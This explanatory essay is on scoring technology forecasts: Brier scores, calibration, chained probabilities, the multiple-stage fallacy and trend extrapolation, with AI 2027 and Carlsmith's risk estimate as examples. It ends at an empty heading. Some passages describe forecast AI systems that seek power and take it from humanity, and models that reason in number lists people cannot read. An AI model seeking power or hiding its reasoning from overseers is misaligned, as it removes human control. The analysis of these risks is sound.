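# Why near-term forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of many technological transitions

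## Two ways a forecast can look far ahead, and what scoring it requires

A technology forecast can look far ahead by covering many years or by covering many transitions, which are changes in the kind of technology in use rather than more of the same kind. The two usually go together, because large changes tend to take time, but two forecasts of artificial intelligence by the same person show that they don't always.

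Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he told the story of AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a second story, which begins in mid-2025 and has AI surpassing humans at every task during 2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay by one of the second story's co-authors, the first story came out largely right. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo how much that record should raise anyone's trust in the sequel. He answered that *AI 2027* was arguably the easier forecast because it looks fewer years ahead. But it looks further ahead in technological change, so people should expect it to be harder in that respect.

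Kokotajlo had already said something similar in 2025, in reply to a forum comment by Thane (2025), who found nothing surprising in *AI 2027* and wondered whether it or the 2021 essay had felt more speculative to write. Kokotajlo chose *AI 2027*. He wrote that the 2021 essay mostly extended ordinary growth trends and worked out their effects on society, whereas *AI 2027* does that for about two years and then things "go wild".

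### From text predictors to an intelligence explosion

Kokotajlo describes the 2021 essay as moving through four kinds of system. A text predictor is a model that has learned to continue a piece of text, so that given "Pleased to meet", it supplies "you". GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model when he wrote the essay, was a text predictor. A text generator is a predictor that its developers have trained further to write in response to instructions; this step produces chatbots. A model that uses chain of thought writes out intermediate steps and works from them before it answers (in 2021 Kokotajlo called these "notes-to-self"). An agent acts towards a goal over many steps, for instance by searching the web, comparing prices and placing an order.

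*AI 2027* goes on to large organisations of agents, which Kokotajlo calls bureaucracies. Many copies of a model divide up a job, call on one another and review one another's work. OpenBrain, the fictional company in the story, runs 200,000 copies at once by March 2027. Online learning means that a model keeps learning while it is in use, instead of staying fixed until the next release. OpenBrain updates its model every day from January 2027. A new architecture is a change in the network's internal design. In the story, a model passes its reasoning back to itself as long lists of numbers instead of words. These lists might carry more than a thousand times as much information, but people would struggle to read them. The last development is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the research produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. By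 March 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms improve four times as fast as they would with human researchers alone.

Those eight stages involve seven transitions, because text predictors already existed in 2021. The first essay forecast three changes over about five years, and *AI 2027* forecasts four more in under three. Even this count is rough, because Kokotajlo's first essay put small bureaucracies under 2022 and some online learning under 2025, so parts of the second list were already there in a smaller form. People can also disagree about what counts as a change of kind. Someone could treat chain of thought as just "more text", and Kokotajlo told Collier that each early step was the obvious next thing to do with the technology at hand. A step like that is probably easier to foresee than an architecture that, as far as he and his co-authors knew in 2025, no leading company had put into its main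 models.

Kokotajlo had meant to continue *What 2026 looks like* past 2026. In a later note beneath the essay, he explained that his unfinished draft for 2027 contained an AI takeover, that he found this part difficult and confusing to write, and that he had wanted to publish the earlier years first. The years that readers can now check are therefore the ones with fewer transitions.

*AI 2027* makes the same distinction within its own scenario. A note at the end of its 2026 chapter explains why Kokotajlo and his co-authors had more confidence in their forecast through 2026 than in what followed. This was partly because the earlier period was nearer, and partly because they could forecast it by extending straight lines through data on computing power, algorithms and benchmark results. In the scenario, AI begins to speed up AI research from 2027, and the lines bend upwards. The co-authors thought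 it plausible that events from then on could run up to about five times slower or faster than they had written.

### Two meanings of "easier to score"

"Easier to score" can mean easier to check or easier to score well on. A forecast is easier to check when its question resolves soon and clearly, so anyone can judge it true or false by criteria that the forecaster fixed in advance. It is easier to score well on when the outcome is more predictable, so a competent forecaster can put a high probability on the right answer. Evidence about forecasting bears on both meanings, and they are easy to confuse.

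A forecast that takes longer to check is not always harder to get right. A guess about a fair coin toss can be checked in a second, but nobody can expect to be right more than 50% of the time. The prediction that the sun will rise on the first morning of the year 3000 is about as safe as any, but no one alive today will see it scored.

Calendar time most directly affects when a forecast can be checked, because standard scoring rules cannot grade it until the event has resolved. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* tries to avoid this wait by scoring forecasts against stand-ins for the outcome. Technological transitions can make the outcome harder to foresee and the question harder to word, because the forecaster has to describe something that does not exist yet.

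A forecast may still be impossible to check once its date arrives. Kokotajlo's 2021 story described AI-driven propaganda transforming public debate by 2026. He told Collier that he had probably been wrong, but that the effect might be as large as he had written without anyone noticing, since the people who run bot farms do not publish their figures.

### What a score needs

Scoring forecasts requires a precise question, a stated probability, an observable outcome, a baseline for comparison and a good number of cases. Kokotajlo's essay shows why the first two matter. He put export controls on chips in his chapter for 2024, and the United States introduced them in late 2022. He was right if the question is whether controls would exist by the end of 2024, but wrong if it is whether they would begin that year. He also attached no probabilities to his events, and told Collier that he had never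 been confident that all of them would happen. Without probabilities, a reader cannot tell whether he was 55% or 95% sure of an event, and so cannot judge how much a miss should count against him.

Given a question, a probability and an outcome, the arithmetic is simple. The Brier score takes its name from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not game by announcing something other than what they believed. In the usual modern form for yes-or-no questions, it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

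(*p* − *y*)²

The score for a set of forecasts is the average of these gaps. Zero is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty in the wrong answer every time. Suppose a forecaster answers five questions:

| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | happened (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | happened (1) | 0.04 |
| C | 0.7 | did not happen (0) | 0.49 |
| D | 0.4 | happened (1) | 0.36 |
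| E | 0.2 | did not happen (0) | 0.04 |

The gaps add up to 0.94, so the Brier score is 0.94 / 5 = 0.188. More than half of the total comes from question C, where the forecaster was somewhat confident in the wrong outcome.

A score of 0.188 is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the score that someone with little or no skill would have got on the same questions. Answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. Answering 60% to everything, the share of the five events that happened, gives 0.24, though nobody would have known that share beforehand. The forecaster beats both by a modest margin.

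Brier's illustration used ten real forecasts of rain. The Weather Bureau forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 and gives scores double the modern ones. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. A weather forecaster can take such a baseline from climate records. There is no record of past intelligence explosions, so the baseline for such a transition is partly a matter of opinion.

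Another forecaster can serve as the baseline, provided both have answered the same questions. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes this comparison, in which two sets of forecasts are scored on the same events and the set with the lower average score is preferred. Someone with a better Brier score on different questions may simply have had easier ones.

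### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

A Brier score combines several things, including calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. In the example, the forecaster gave an average probability of 0.7 to the events that happened and 0.45 to the others, which shows some discrimination.

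A forecaster who says 30% every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Brier's paper contains the opposite case, a series of 85 rain forecasts that separated wetter occasions from drier ones but were poorly calibrated. It rained 7% of the time when the forecaster gave rain a chance below 20%, and half the time when the forecaster gave it 80% or more. The high probabilities were far too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

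Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, divide an average score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Allan Murphy published the original version of this split in 1973, according to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026). The uncertainty term reflects how difficult the questions were and does not depend on the forecaster. To calculate the three terms, Dimitriadis and colleagues first use the outcomes to recalibrate the forecasts. They order the forecasts from lowest to highest and, wherever the outcomes run against that order, pool neighbouring forecasts and replace each with the group's observed frequency. In the example, questions D (0.4, happened) and C (0.7, did not) are out of order, so both become 0.5; E becomes 0, and A and B become 1. The recalibrated forecasts score 0.10. Miscalibration is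 how much worse the original forecasts scored than the recalibrated ones, 0.188 − 0.10 = 0.088. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast of 60%, 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. Uncertainty is the constant forecast's score, 0.24. The original score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, 0.088 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.188.

The second meaning of "easier to score" enters the arithmetic through the uncertainty term. If 95% of the answers in a set of questions are yes, a forecaster who says 95% every time scores 0.0475 without distinguishing the questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no. The term is only a rough guide to difficulty because it measures how evenly the outcomes split, and evenly split outcomes can still be easy to predict, such as whether the sun will be up at a given hour.

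### Why honesty pays

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and states a probability of *x*, her expected Brier penalty is 0.7(1 − *x*)² + 0.3*x*². This is smallest when *x* is 0.7, where the expected penalty is 0.21, compared with 0.30 for stating 1.0 and 0.25 for stating 0.5.

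Some natural ways of keeping score don't fully have this property. If a forecaster counts how often she was on the right side of 50%, then forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score, and she has no reason to say which she means. False certainty can also worsen a score. If the forecaster in the example had rounded every answer to 0 or 1, she would have been right on three of the five questions and scored 0.40, which is worse than if she had said 50% throughout.

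The logarithmic score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes as the basis of the forecasting site's scores, is also proper but much harsher at the extremes. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, whereas the Brier penalty is at most 1. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The choice of rule could also decide whether a forecaster who wrongly dismissed a transition as impossible can make up for the mistake with later forecasts.

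Honesty does not guarantee a good score. A forecaster who correctly believes that an event has a 50% chance, and says so, will score 0.25 whether or not it happens. If distant transitions are less predictable than next year's trends, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will tend to score worse on them, and the worse score will not be evidence of poor judgement.

### How many cases

Five forecasts are too few to show much. If question C had gone the other way, the Brier score in the example would have fallen from 0.188 to 0.108, with no change in the forecaster's ability. Calibration needs even more cases, because each probability has to come up often enough to compare it with how often the events happened. Dimitriadis and colleagues looked at 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger. The usual calibration check sorts such forecasts into bins by stated probability and compares the probabilities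 in each bin with how often it rained. For one of the forecasting methods, using nine, ten or eleven bins gave drastically different pictures of its calibration.

The margins of error that Dimitriadis and colleagues calculate also assume that the cases are independent, or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive days of weather only roughly meet that condition. A scenario like Kokotajlo's does not meet it, because he wrote each year by taking the previous year as given. If the agents predicted in one chapter never appear, the organisations of agents predicted in a later chapter won't either.

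## Probability theory: what each added transition does to a forecast

In a scenario where each step builds on the one before, every added transition is one more thing that has to happen. The product rule says how much this costs. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

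Longer chains work the same way, with each event conditional on everything before it. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, a chain of four steps has a probability of 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, and a chain of eight has a probability of 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17. For all eight steps to have an even chance of happening, each would need to be about 92% likely.

Kokotajlo's two stories contain seven transitions between them. If we assign each a made-up probability of 80%, someone forecasting all seven in 2021 would have had a 21% chance of being right. *AI 2027* took the first three as given and needed four more, so it was only slightly harder to get right than the first story, with a 41% chance against 51%. The difference grows if the early transitions were the obvious ones. At 95% for each of the first three and 60% for each of the last four, the chances are 86% for the first story and 13%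 for the second.

The number of steps means little by itself, because any step can be split in two. A step with a probability of 0.8 could become two steps at about 0.89 each without changing the probability of the whole chain. An added transition lowers that probability only if it adds something that could fail after everything before it has succeeded.

Scenarios also contain many details that are not transitions. Kokotajlo told Collier that people rarely make predictions in the form of a full story, because a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. A hundred details, each with a 95% chance given the others, would all come true about 0.6% of the time. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told Filan in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that he and his co-authors wanted specific hypotheses people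 could argue with, even if a particular one was unlikely. For instance, they had to give the AIs in the story a definite set of goals, and Lifland recalled thinking that the set they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

A story that takes the likeliest event at every point will be too uneventful as a whole. Lifland's example was a 3% chance each month that something "super crazy" happens. Such a story would never include this event, because in any given month it probably won't happen, but the chance of at least one over 30 months is about 60%. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably still had too few surprises.

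### Why a detailed story can feel likelier than a vague one

Adding a detail to a story can make it more convincing, but it can't make it more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the error of judging a story more probable with an added detail than without it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. Most respondents thought it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That can't be correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

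Some people may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its event was a special case of the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

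Kokotajlo told Collier that writing out a scenario can change the writer's mind in either direction. Sometimes an idea that seemed crazy turns out to consist of steps that each make sense, and sometimes the writer finds plot holes they can't fix. A plot hole is good evidence against a story, but sensible steps are weaker evidence for it, because a story with eight steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, will probably not happen.

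### What happens to the dates

Someone who foresees every transition can still get the dates badly wrong. Suppose eight transitions are certain to happen one after another, with an average gap of one year. Each gap typically differs from that average by about 0.6 years (its standard deviation). The best guess for the last transition is eight years from now, and the likely error in that guess depends on whether the delays are independent of one another.

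If the gaps are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. Eight gaps, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 years, have a total variance of 8 × 0.36 = 2.88. The standard deviation of the total is then √2.88 ≈ 1.7 years, which is less than the sum of the individual standard deviations because long and short gaps partly cancel. If one common pace drives all the gaps, they all run long or short together, so the standard deviations themselves add up, to 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 years.

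Most real cases probably lie somewhere between the two. For *n* gaps with the same standard deviation *s*, and a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, the variance of the total is

*ns*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

| Number of gaps | Average total (years) | Standard deviation if independent | If the correlation is 0.5 | If one pace drives them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
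| 8 | 8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve, a forecast of the first transition has about a 90% chance of being right to within a year. For the eighth transition, the chance falls to about 44% if the gaps between transitions are independent, and to about 17% if they share a common pace.

AI transitions share several causes, such as investment, chip supply and the number of researchers. *AI 2027* links them even more closely, because in its story each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. *AI 2027* warns that events after 2026 could run about five times faster or slower than in the story, a range that fits transitions with a common pace much better than transitions with independent delays. A stretch that takes ten months in the story would take two months at one extreme and just over four years at the other.

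Delays can also offset one another. While researchers are stuck on one problem, companies may keep buying chips, and the next transition may then take less time. This negative correlation would make the final date less uncertain than if the delays were independent.

One advantage of a common pace is that early delays help the forecaster predict later ones. If the first gap takes 1.6 years instead of one, the best guess for the other seven is still seven years in total if the gaps are independent, but 11.2 years if they share a common pace. The forecaster can then correct the later dates long before they arrive. This correction works only while the pace stays the same, so it would fail in an intelligence explosion, which by definition changes the pace.

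### Forecasts that nobody gets to test

Many claims in a long scenario are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that others have happened. For example, *AI 2027* describes how governments would respond to AI that automates research. If no such AI appears, the description will be neither right nor wrong.

If each step in a chain has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, a forecast about step five that is conditional on the first four has a 41% chance of being tested. A forecast about step nine that is conditional on the first eight has a 17% chance. Someone who makes a conditional forecast for each of the first eight steps can expect about four of them to resolve, and these will always be the earliest ones. The forecaster's record will therefore consist mostly of near transitions and provide little evidence about their accuracy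 on distant ones.

In some fields, forecasters could make up for this with more cases. To get 50 resolved forecasts about step five, a forecaster could forecast 122 separate chains. For step nine, she would need 298. That might work for clinical trials or building projects, because new ones start every year. But the transition from chatbots to agents happens once, so all forecasts of what comes after it depend on the same event.

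An unconditional question about a later step can't be voided if an earlier step fails, but its answer is less informative. In the example, the probability that step five happens by 2030 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster may have been wrong about the fifth step, or the chain may have stopped at the second, and the score is the same in both cases. Readers can tell which it was only if the forecaster wrote down a separate probability for each step beforehand.

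### Why the raw score can improve

One might expect forecasts of long chains to get bad Brier scores. Often they get good ones. Consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability of *p*. Her expected score is the penalty for each outcome, weighted by how often that outcome occurs:

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *p*) + *p*] = *p*(1 − *p*)

This is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and it falls towards zero as the event becomes either very likely or very unlikely. Lengthening a chain of 80% steps makes the expected score worse at first and then better:

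| Steps in the chain | Probability that all of them happen | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.242 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.140 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.064 |

The forecaster has a better expected score on the eight-step chain than on a single step because she is assigning a low probability to an unlikely outcome, although she knows nothing more about how technology will develop. In a set containing only such chains, her miscalibration and discrimination are both zero, so all of the improvement comes from the uncertainty term. This matters for real data too, because many questions about distant events resolve as no.

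The same algebra gives the cost of a wrong probability. If an event really has a probability of *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

so the error adds only the square of the gap. Someone who dismisses every eight-step chain as impossible will score 0.168 on average, compared with 0.140 for the perfectly calibrated forecaster. For an event with a true probability of 5%, flat dismissal costs just 0.0025. It would take a very large number of questions to tell the careful forecaster from the dismissive one by their Brier scores, and the few cases that matter most are the ones in which the unlikely thing happens. The logarithmic score, with its unlimited penalty for a wrong 0%, separates them more sharply.

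### Multiplying the wrong numbers

The product rule is a theorem, but people can easily misuse it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. He objects to arguments that divide an outcome into stages, give each stage a middling probability and multiply the probabilities to get a tiny number. He thinks this method can make almost any outcome look unlikely, including many that go on to happen.

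In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican nominee. He put Trump's chance of passing each one at no more than 50%, and arrived at about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, whereas prediction markets gave Trump about 75%.

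The criticism concerns the 25%. If Trump has already won four contests, Silver was probably wrong about Republican voters, and the fifth and sixth stages should look much easier than they did in August. Trump's victory does not show that 2% was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen, and Arbital concedes that a low probability might have been reasonable in 2015. The market price shows how far opinion can move when the early stages happen, but it does not prove Silver wrong, because traders had seven months of news that he could not have used.

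An artificial example shows the size of the error. Suppose the world is either fast, with each step having a 95% chance of success, or slow, with each having a 50% chance, and the forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. The probability that six steps in a row succeed is 0.95⁶ = 0.735 in the fast world and 0.5⁶ = 0.016 in the slow one. The correct forecast is the average of the two, 0.375.

Someone who considers each step separately will reason differently. With no knowledge of which world it is, any one step has a probability of (0.95 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.725. Multiplying six of these gives 0.145, less than half the correct figure. The mistake is to use 0.725 every time. Each success is evidence that the world is fast, so the probability of the next step should rise:

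| Step | Chance that the world is fast, given the earlier successes | Probability of this step | Probability of every step so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.795 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.852 | 0.491 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.893 | 0.439 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.918 | 0.403 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.933 | 0.375 |

By the sixth step the forecaster should be 93% confident, which would have seemed reckless at the start. A forecaster who used 0.725 for every step, and so gave a forecast of 0.145, has an expected Brier score of 0.287, worse than the 0.25 from a forecast of 50%.

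The common cause in this example is the same kind of thing as the common pace in the earlier one, but has different effects. It makes the date of the last transition harder to predict and the whole chain more likely to succeed.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people don't update far enough, even when they know they should, because imagining a surprise affects them much less than experiencing one. He says they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome and avoid extreme probabilities. If an outcome with a 90% chance is divided into eight steps, the steps must average about 98.7% each, so someone who never goes above 90% will end up with at most 43%. A sceptic can lower the estimate further by adding more steps.

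He concluded that people should give up the method. Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had called one of his posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for someone who signed up. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote explained. For instance, he thought it unlikely that a simulated person would be too expensive to run, because a society that had learned to simulate people would very likely have cheap computers. He also saw no serious second route to revival. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before calculating the odds what probability would persuade him to sign up.

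He accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that it is hard to imagine being in a world where A, B and C have already happened, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. In an earlier version, his "other" categories alone added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he came to see as a fault.

jefftk also pointed out that businesses use the method all the time. A company that wants to know how many visitors to its website will become customers estimates what fraction get past each stage and multiplies the fractions, and he thought that this works much better than guessing the total. He is probably right about websites, but the comparison helps AI forecasters less than it seems to. Thousands of people pass through a website, so the company can measure what fraction of those who reach the third page go on to the fourth. These are conditional probabilities taken from data.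 Nobody has watched a thousand civilisations get as far as automated AI research and counted how many went on to an intelligence explosion.

Kaufman noted that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples of failure, one of them Kaufman's own post, and asked readers for more cases, successful or not. Two examples are too few to show how often the method fails, or whether it does worse than guessing the final probability directly.

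### A 0.4% chance of transformative AGI

In 2023, Sanders and Allyn-Feuer used the method on a large scale to estimate the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. They meant AI that could do nearly any human task for $25 an hour or less. This definition excludes superhuman AI that is too expensive to use widely and cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities.

In "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders divided the outcome into ten steps, covering software, hardware and political or social disruption, and gave each a probability conditional on the ones before. They put 60% on the necessary algorithms, 40% on a way of training AI quickly enough on tasks in the physical world, 16% on operating costs falling far enough and 46% on a sufficient expansion of chip and power production. The highest figure for any step was 95%. Multiplying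 all ten gave 0.4%. An overall probability of 10% would have required an average of about 79% per step, which they considered unreasonably high.

One critic objected that the steps overlapped. If 60% was the chance of having good enough algorithms, he did not see why later steps should lower the forecast further for algorithms that trained too slowly or cost too much to run. He also thought that strength in one area could make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms need less computing power, so the hardware might not have to reach the level assumed in the estimate. He compared the approach to finding the chance that the sum of five random quantities exceeds its average by requiring each one to exceed its own average. If the quantities are independent and symmetrical, this method gives one in 32, but the correct answer is one in two.

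Sanders denied this, saying that their probabilities were conditional and that the 46% for chips and power would have been far lower if they had not assumed success with the earlier steps. The critic withdrew some of his objection after reading further, because their section on operating costs allowed for algorithms much more efficient than the human brain. Sanders and the critic still disagreed about whether the steps were necessary. The critic expected AI to automate research first and then use that research to solve the problem of physical work. Sanders accepted that this was possible, but still expected the need for slow and expensive real-world experience to hold AI back, as it had held back self-driving cars.

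Another objection was that the forecast overstated the effect of derailments, such as wars and pandemics. These were the steps after the first five, which had a combined probability of about 1%. If the first five succeed by 2043, no earlier disaster can have stopped them, and they will probably have succeeded only just in time, leaving few years for a later one. The objection is sound unless the first five figures already assumed a world without derailments. But removing the derailments altogether would only raise the forecast from 0.4% to about 1%. The figures of 16% and 40% lower it far more.

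Sanders defended the low total partly by saying how uncertain he and Allyn-Feuer were about each component. He argued that this uncertainty led to the small product, and that the people who expected AGI by 2043 were the overconfident ones. This seems to be where the two sides differ. Multiplying by 40% is correct if it is a measured chance that a necessary step succeeds. But if it means "we don't know", the forecaster's ignorance about one step probably extends to the others, as in the example of the fast and slow worlds. Multiplying ten such figures then produces near-certainty that the outcome won't happen, which ignorance about the steps doesn't justify.

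### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used the same method with more hesitation to estimate the chance that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070 and so destroy its long-term potential. He considered systems that would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They would also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

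| Premise, each conditional on those above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
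| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His comments suggest that he tried to condition each step on the last. He wrote that the fourth premise became much more likely once he assumed the second and third, because people would then be building dangerous systems that were tempting to use. Yudkowsky's criticism of Silver could still apply to the fifth premise. Someone who had watched AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage while trying to gain power might well put the chance of complete takeover above 40%. If that chance were 70%, the total would be 9%. The third and fifth premises may also share a cause. If AI abilities improve in sudden jumps, safe systems will be harder to build, and people will have less time to contain the unsafe ones.

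Carlsmith himself warned that people may not adjust enough for the earlier premises, that a longer list of premises can push the final probability down, and that the conclusion could be true even if some premises were false. He rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reversed the questions, estimating the probabilities of things going well, and got a matching 95%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although he admitted that the test was weak because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

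He also defended using several premises. A short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. Some outcomes do depend on many conditions, and a bias in one method does not make another method better.

His total was very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities he multiplied. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double it, and few people could say with confidence that any one of those figures was better or worse than the original. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind, and by May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%.

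This forecast will be difficult to score even in 2070. Carlsmith did not think his premises were precise enough for a prediction market, and he worried that making them more precise would leave out many of the cases he cared about. The later premises could also become void questions. The fifth can be tested only if the first four all come true, and his figures give that a 14% chance.

### Several routes to the same place

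A chain gives the probability of reaching an outcome by one route. If other routes exist, the outcome is more likely than the chain's estimate. Carlsmith called his 5% a lower bound for this reason. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, for example, without the strong incentives in his second premise. He guessed that scenarios outside his six premises might add a percentage point or two. Similarly, Trump avoided the sixth stage in Silver's chain, a fight at the party convention, by winning enough delegates beforehand.

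When routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is easiest to find by subtracting the chance that they all fail from 100%. If each of three routes has eight steps, and each step has an 80% chance of success, a single route has a 17% chance of succeeding (0.8⁸). The chance that all three fail is (1 − 0.8⁸)³, or about 58%, which leaves a 42% chance that at least one succeeds. The gain is smaller if the routes are likely to fail together, as they might if they all depend on the same supply of chips.

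Combining many independent routes to an outcome can overstate its probability, which is the opposite error to the multiple-stage fallacy Yudkowsky describes. Ten independent routes at 5% each give about a 40% chance of success, but if each route's true chance is 1%, the total is about 10%. A person who wants an outcome to look likely can keep adding routes, just as a sceptic can keep adding stages to make it look unlikely.

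In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted about the right year for the arrival of AI agents but the wrong way of training them. He expected companies to produce agents in 2025 by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. He told Collier that this training prediction was "totally wrong", since companies trained their models on coding, mathematics and web research instead.

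Whether this counts as a success depends on the question. "Will there be capable AI agents in 2025?" resolves as yes, and "Will companies create them by training language models on games?" resolves as no. A question about the outcome alone is easier to get right because any route to it counts, including those the forecaster didn't think of.

In a longer scenario, though, an error about how one transition happens can matter little to the forecast of that transition but affect later ones. Part of the trouble in *AI 2027* comes from a model that reasons in lists of numbers. If companies reach equally capable systems that still reason in readable text, the forecast of capability will have been right, but one cause of the events in later chapters will be missing.

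## Trend data: how far a measured series can be extended

A quantity with a long measured history is much easier to forecast than a chain of unprecedented transitions. The forecaster can extend the trend and use past data to check how far off the same method would have been.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) extended measured cost trends for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They started from Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Many other technologies also improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, though usually a much smaller one.

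### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, so −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. The noise *n*ₜ is a random shock with a standard deviation of *K*. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate. Many people would instead draw a straight line through the logarithms and treat each year's cost as scattered around it, so that a bad year has no effect on the next.

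To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the past *m* years and apply it *τ* times to the latest cost. Future shocks are one source of error. They are independent, so their variances add up to *τK*². The other source is the estimated drift, which has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats this mistake in every year of the forecast, so it contributes *τ*²*K*²/*m*. (Independent delays and a common pace had the same two effects on the date of the eighth transition.) In units of *K*², the expected squared error is

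(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The fraction in front allows for the forecaster having to estimate *K* from the same record, and it is close to 1 unless the record is short. Taking the square root gives the typical error, here in multiples of *K*:

| Years ahead | 5-year record | 16-year record | 33-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
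| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

When a forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back, uncertainty about the slope and later changes in the technology contribute equally to the error. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the slope contributes more.

### How the formula fared

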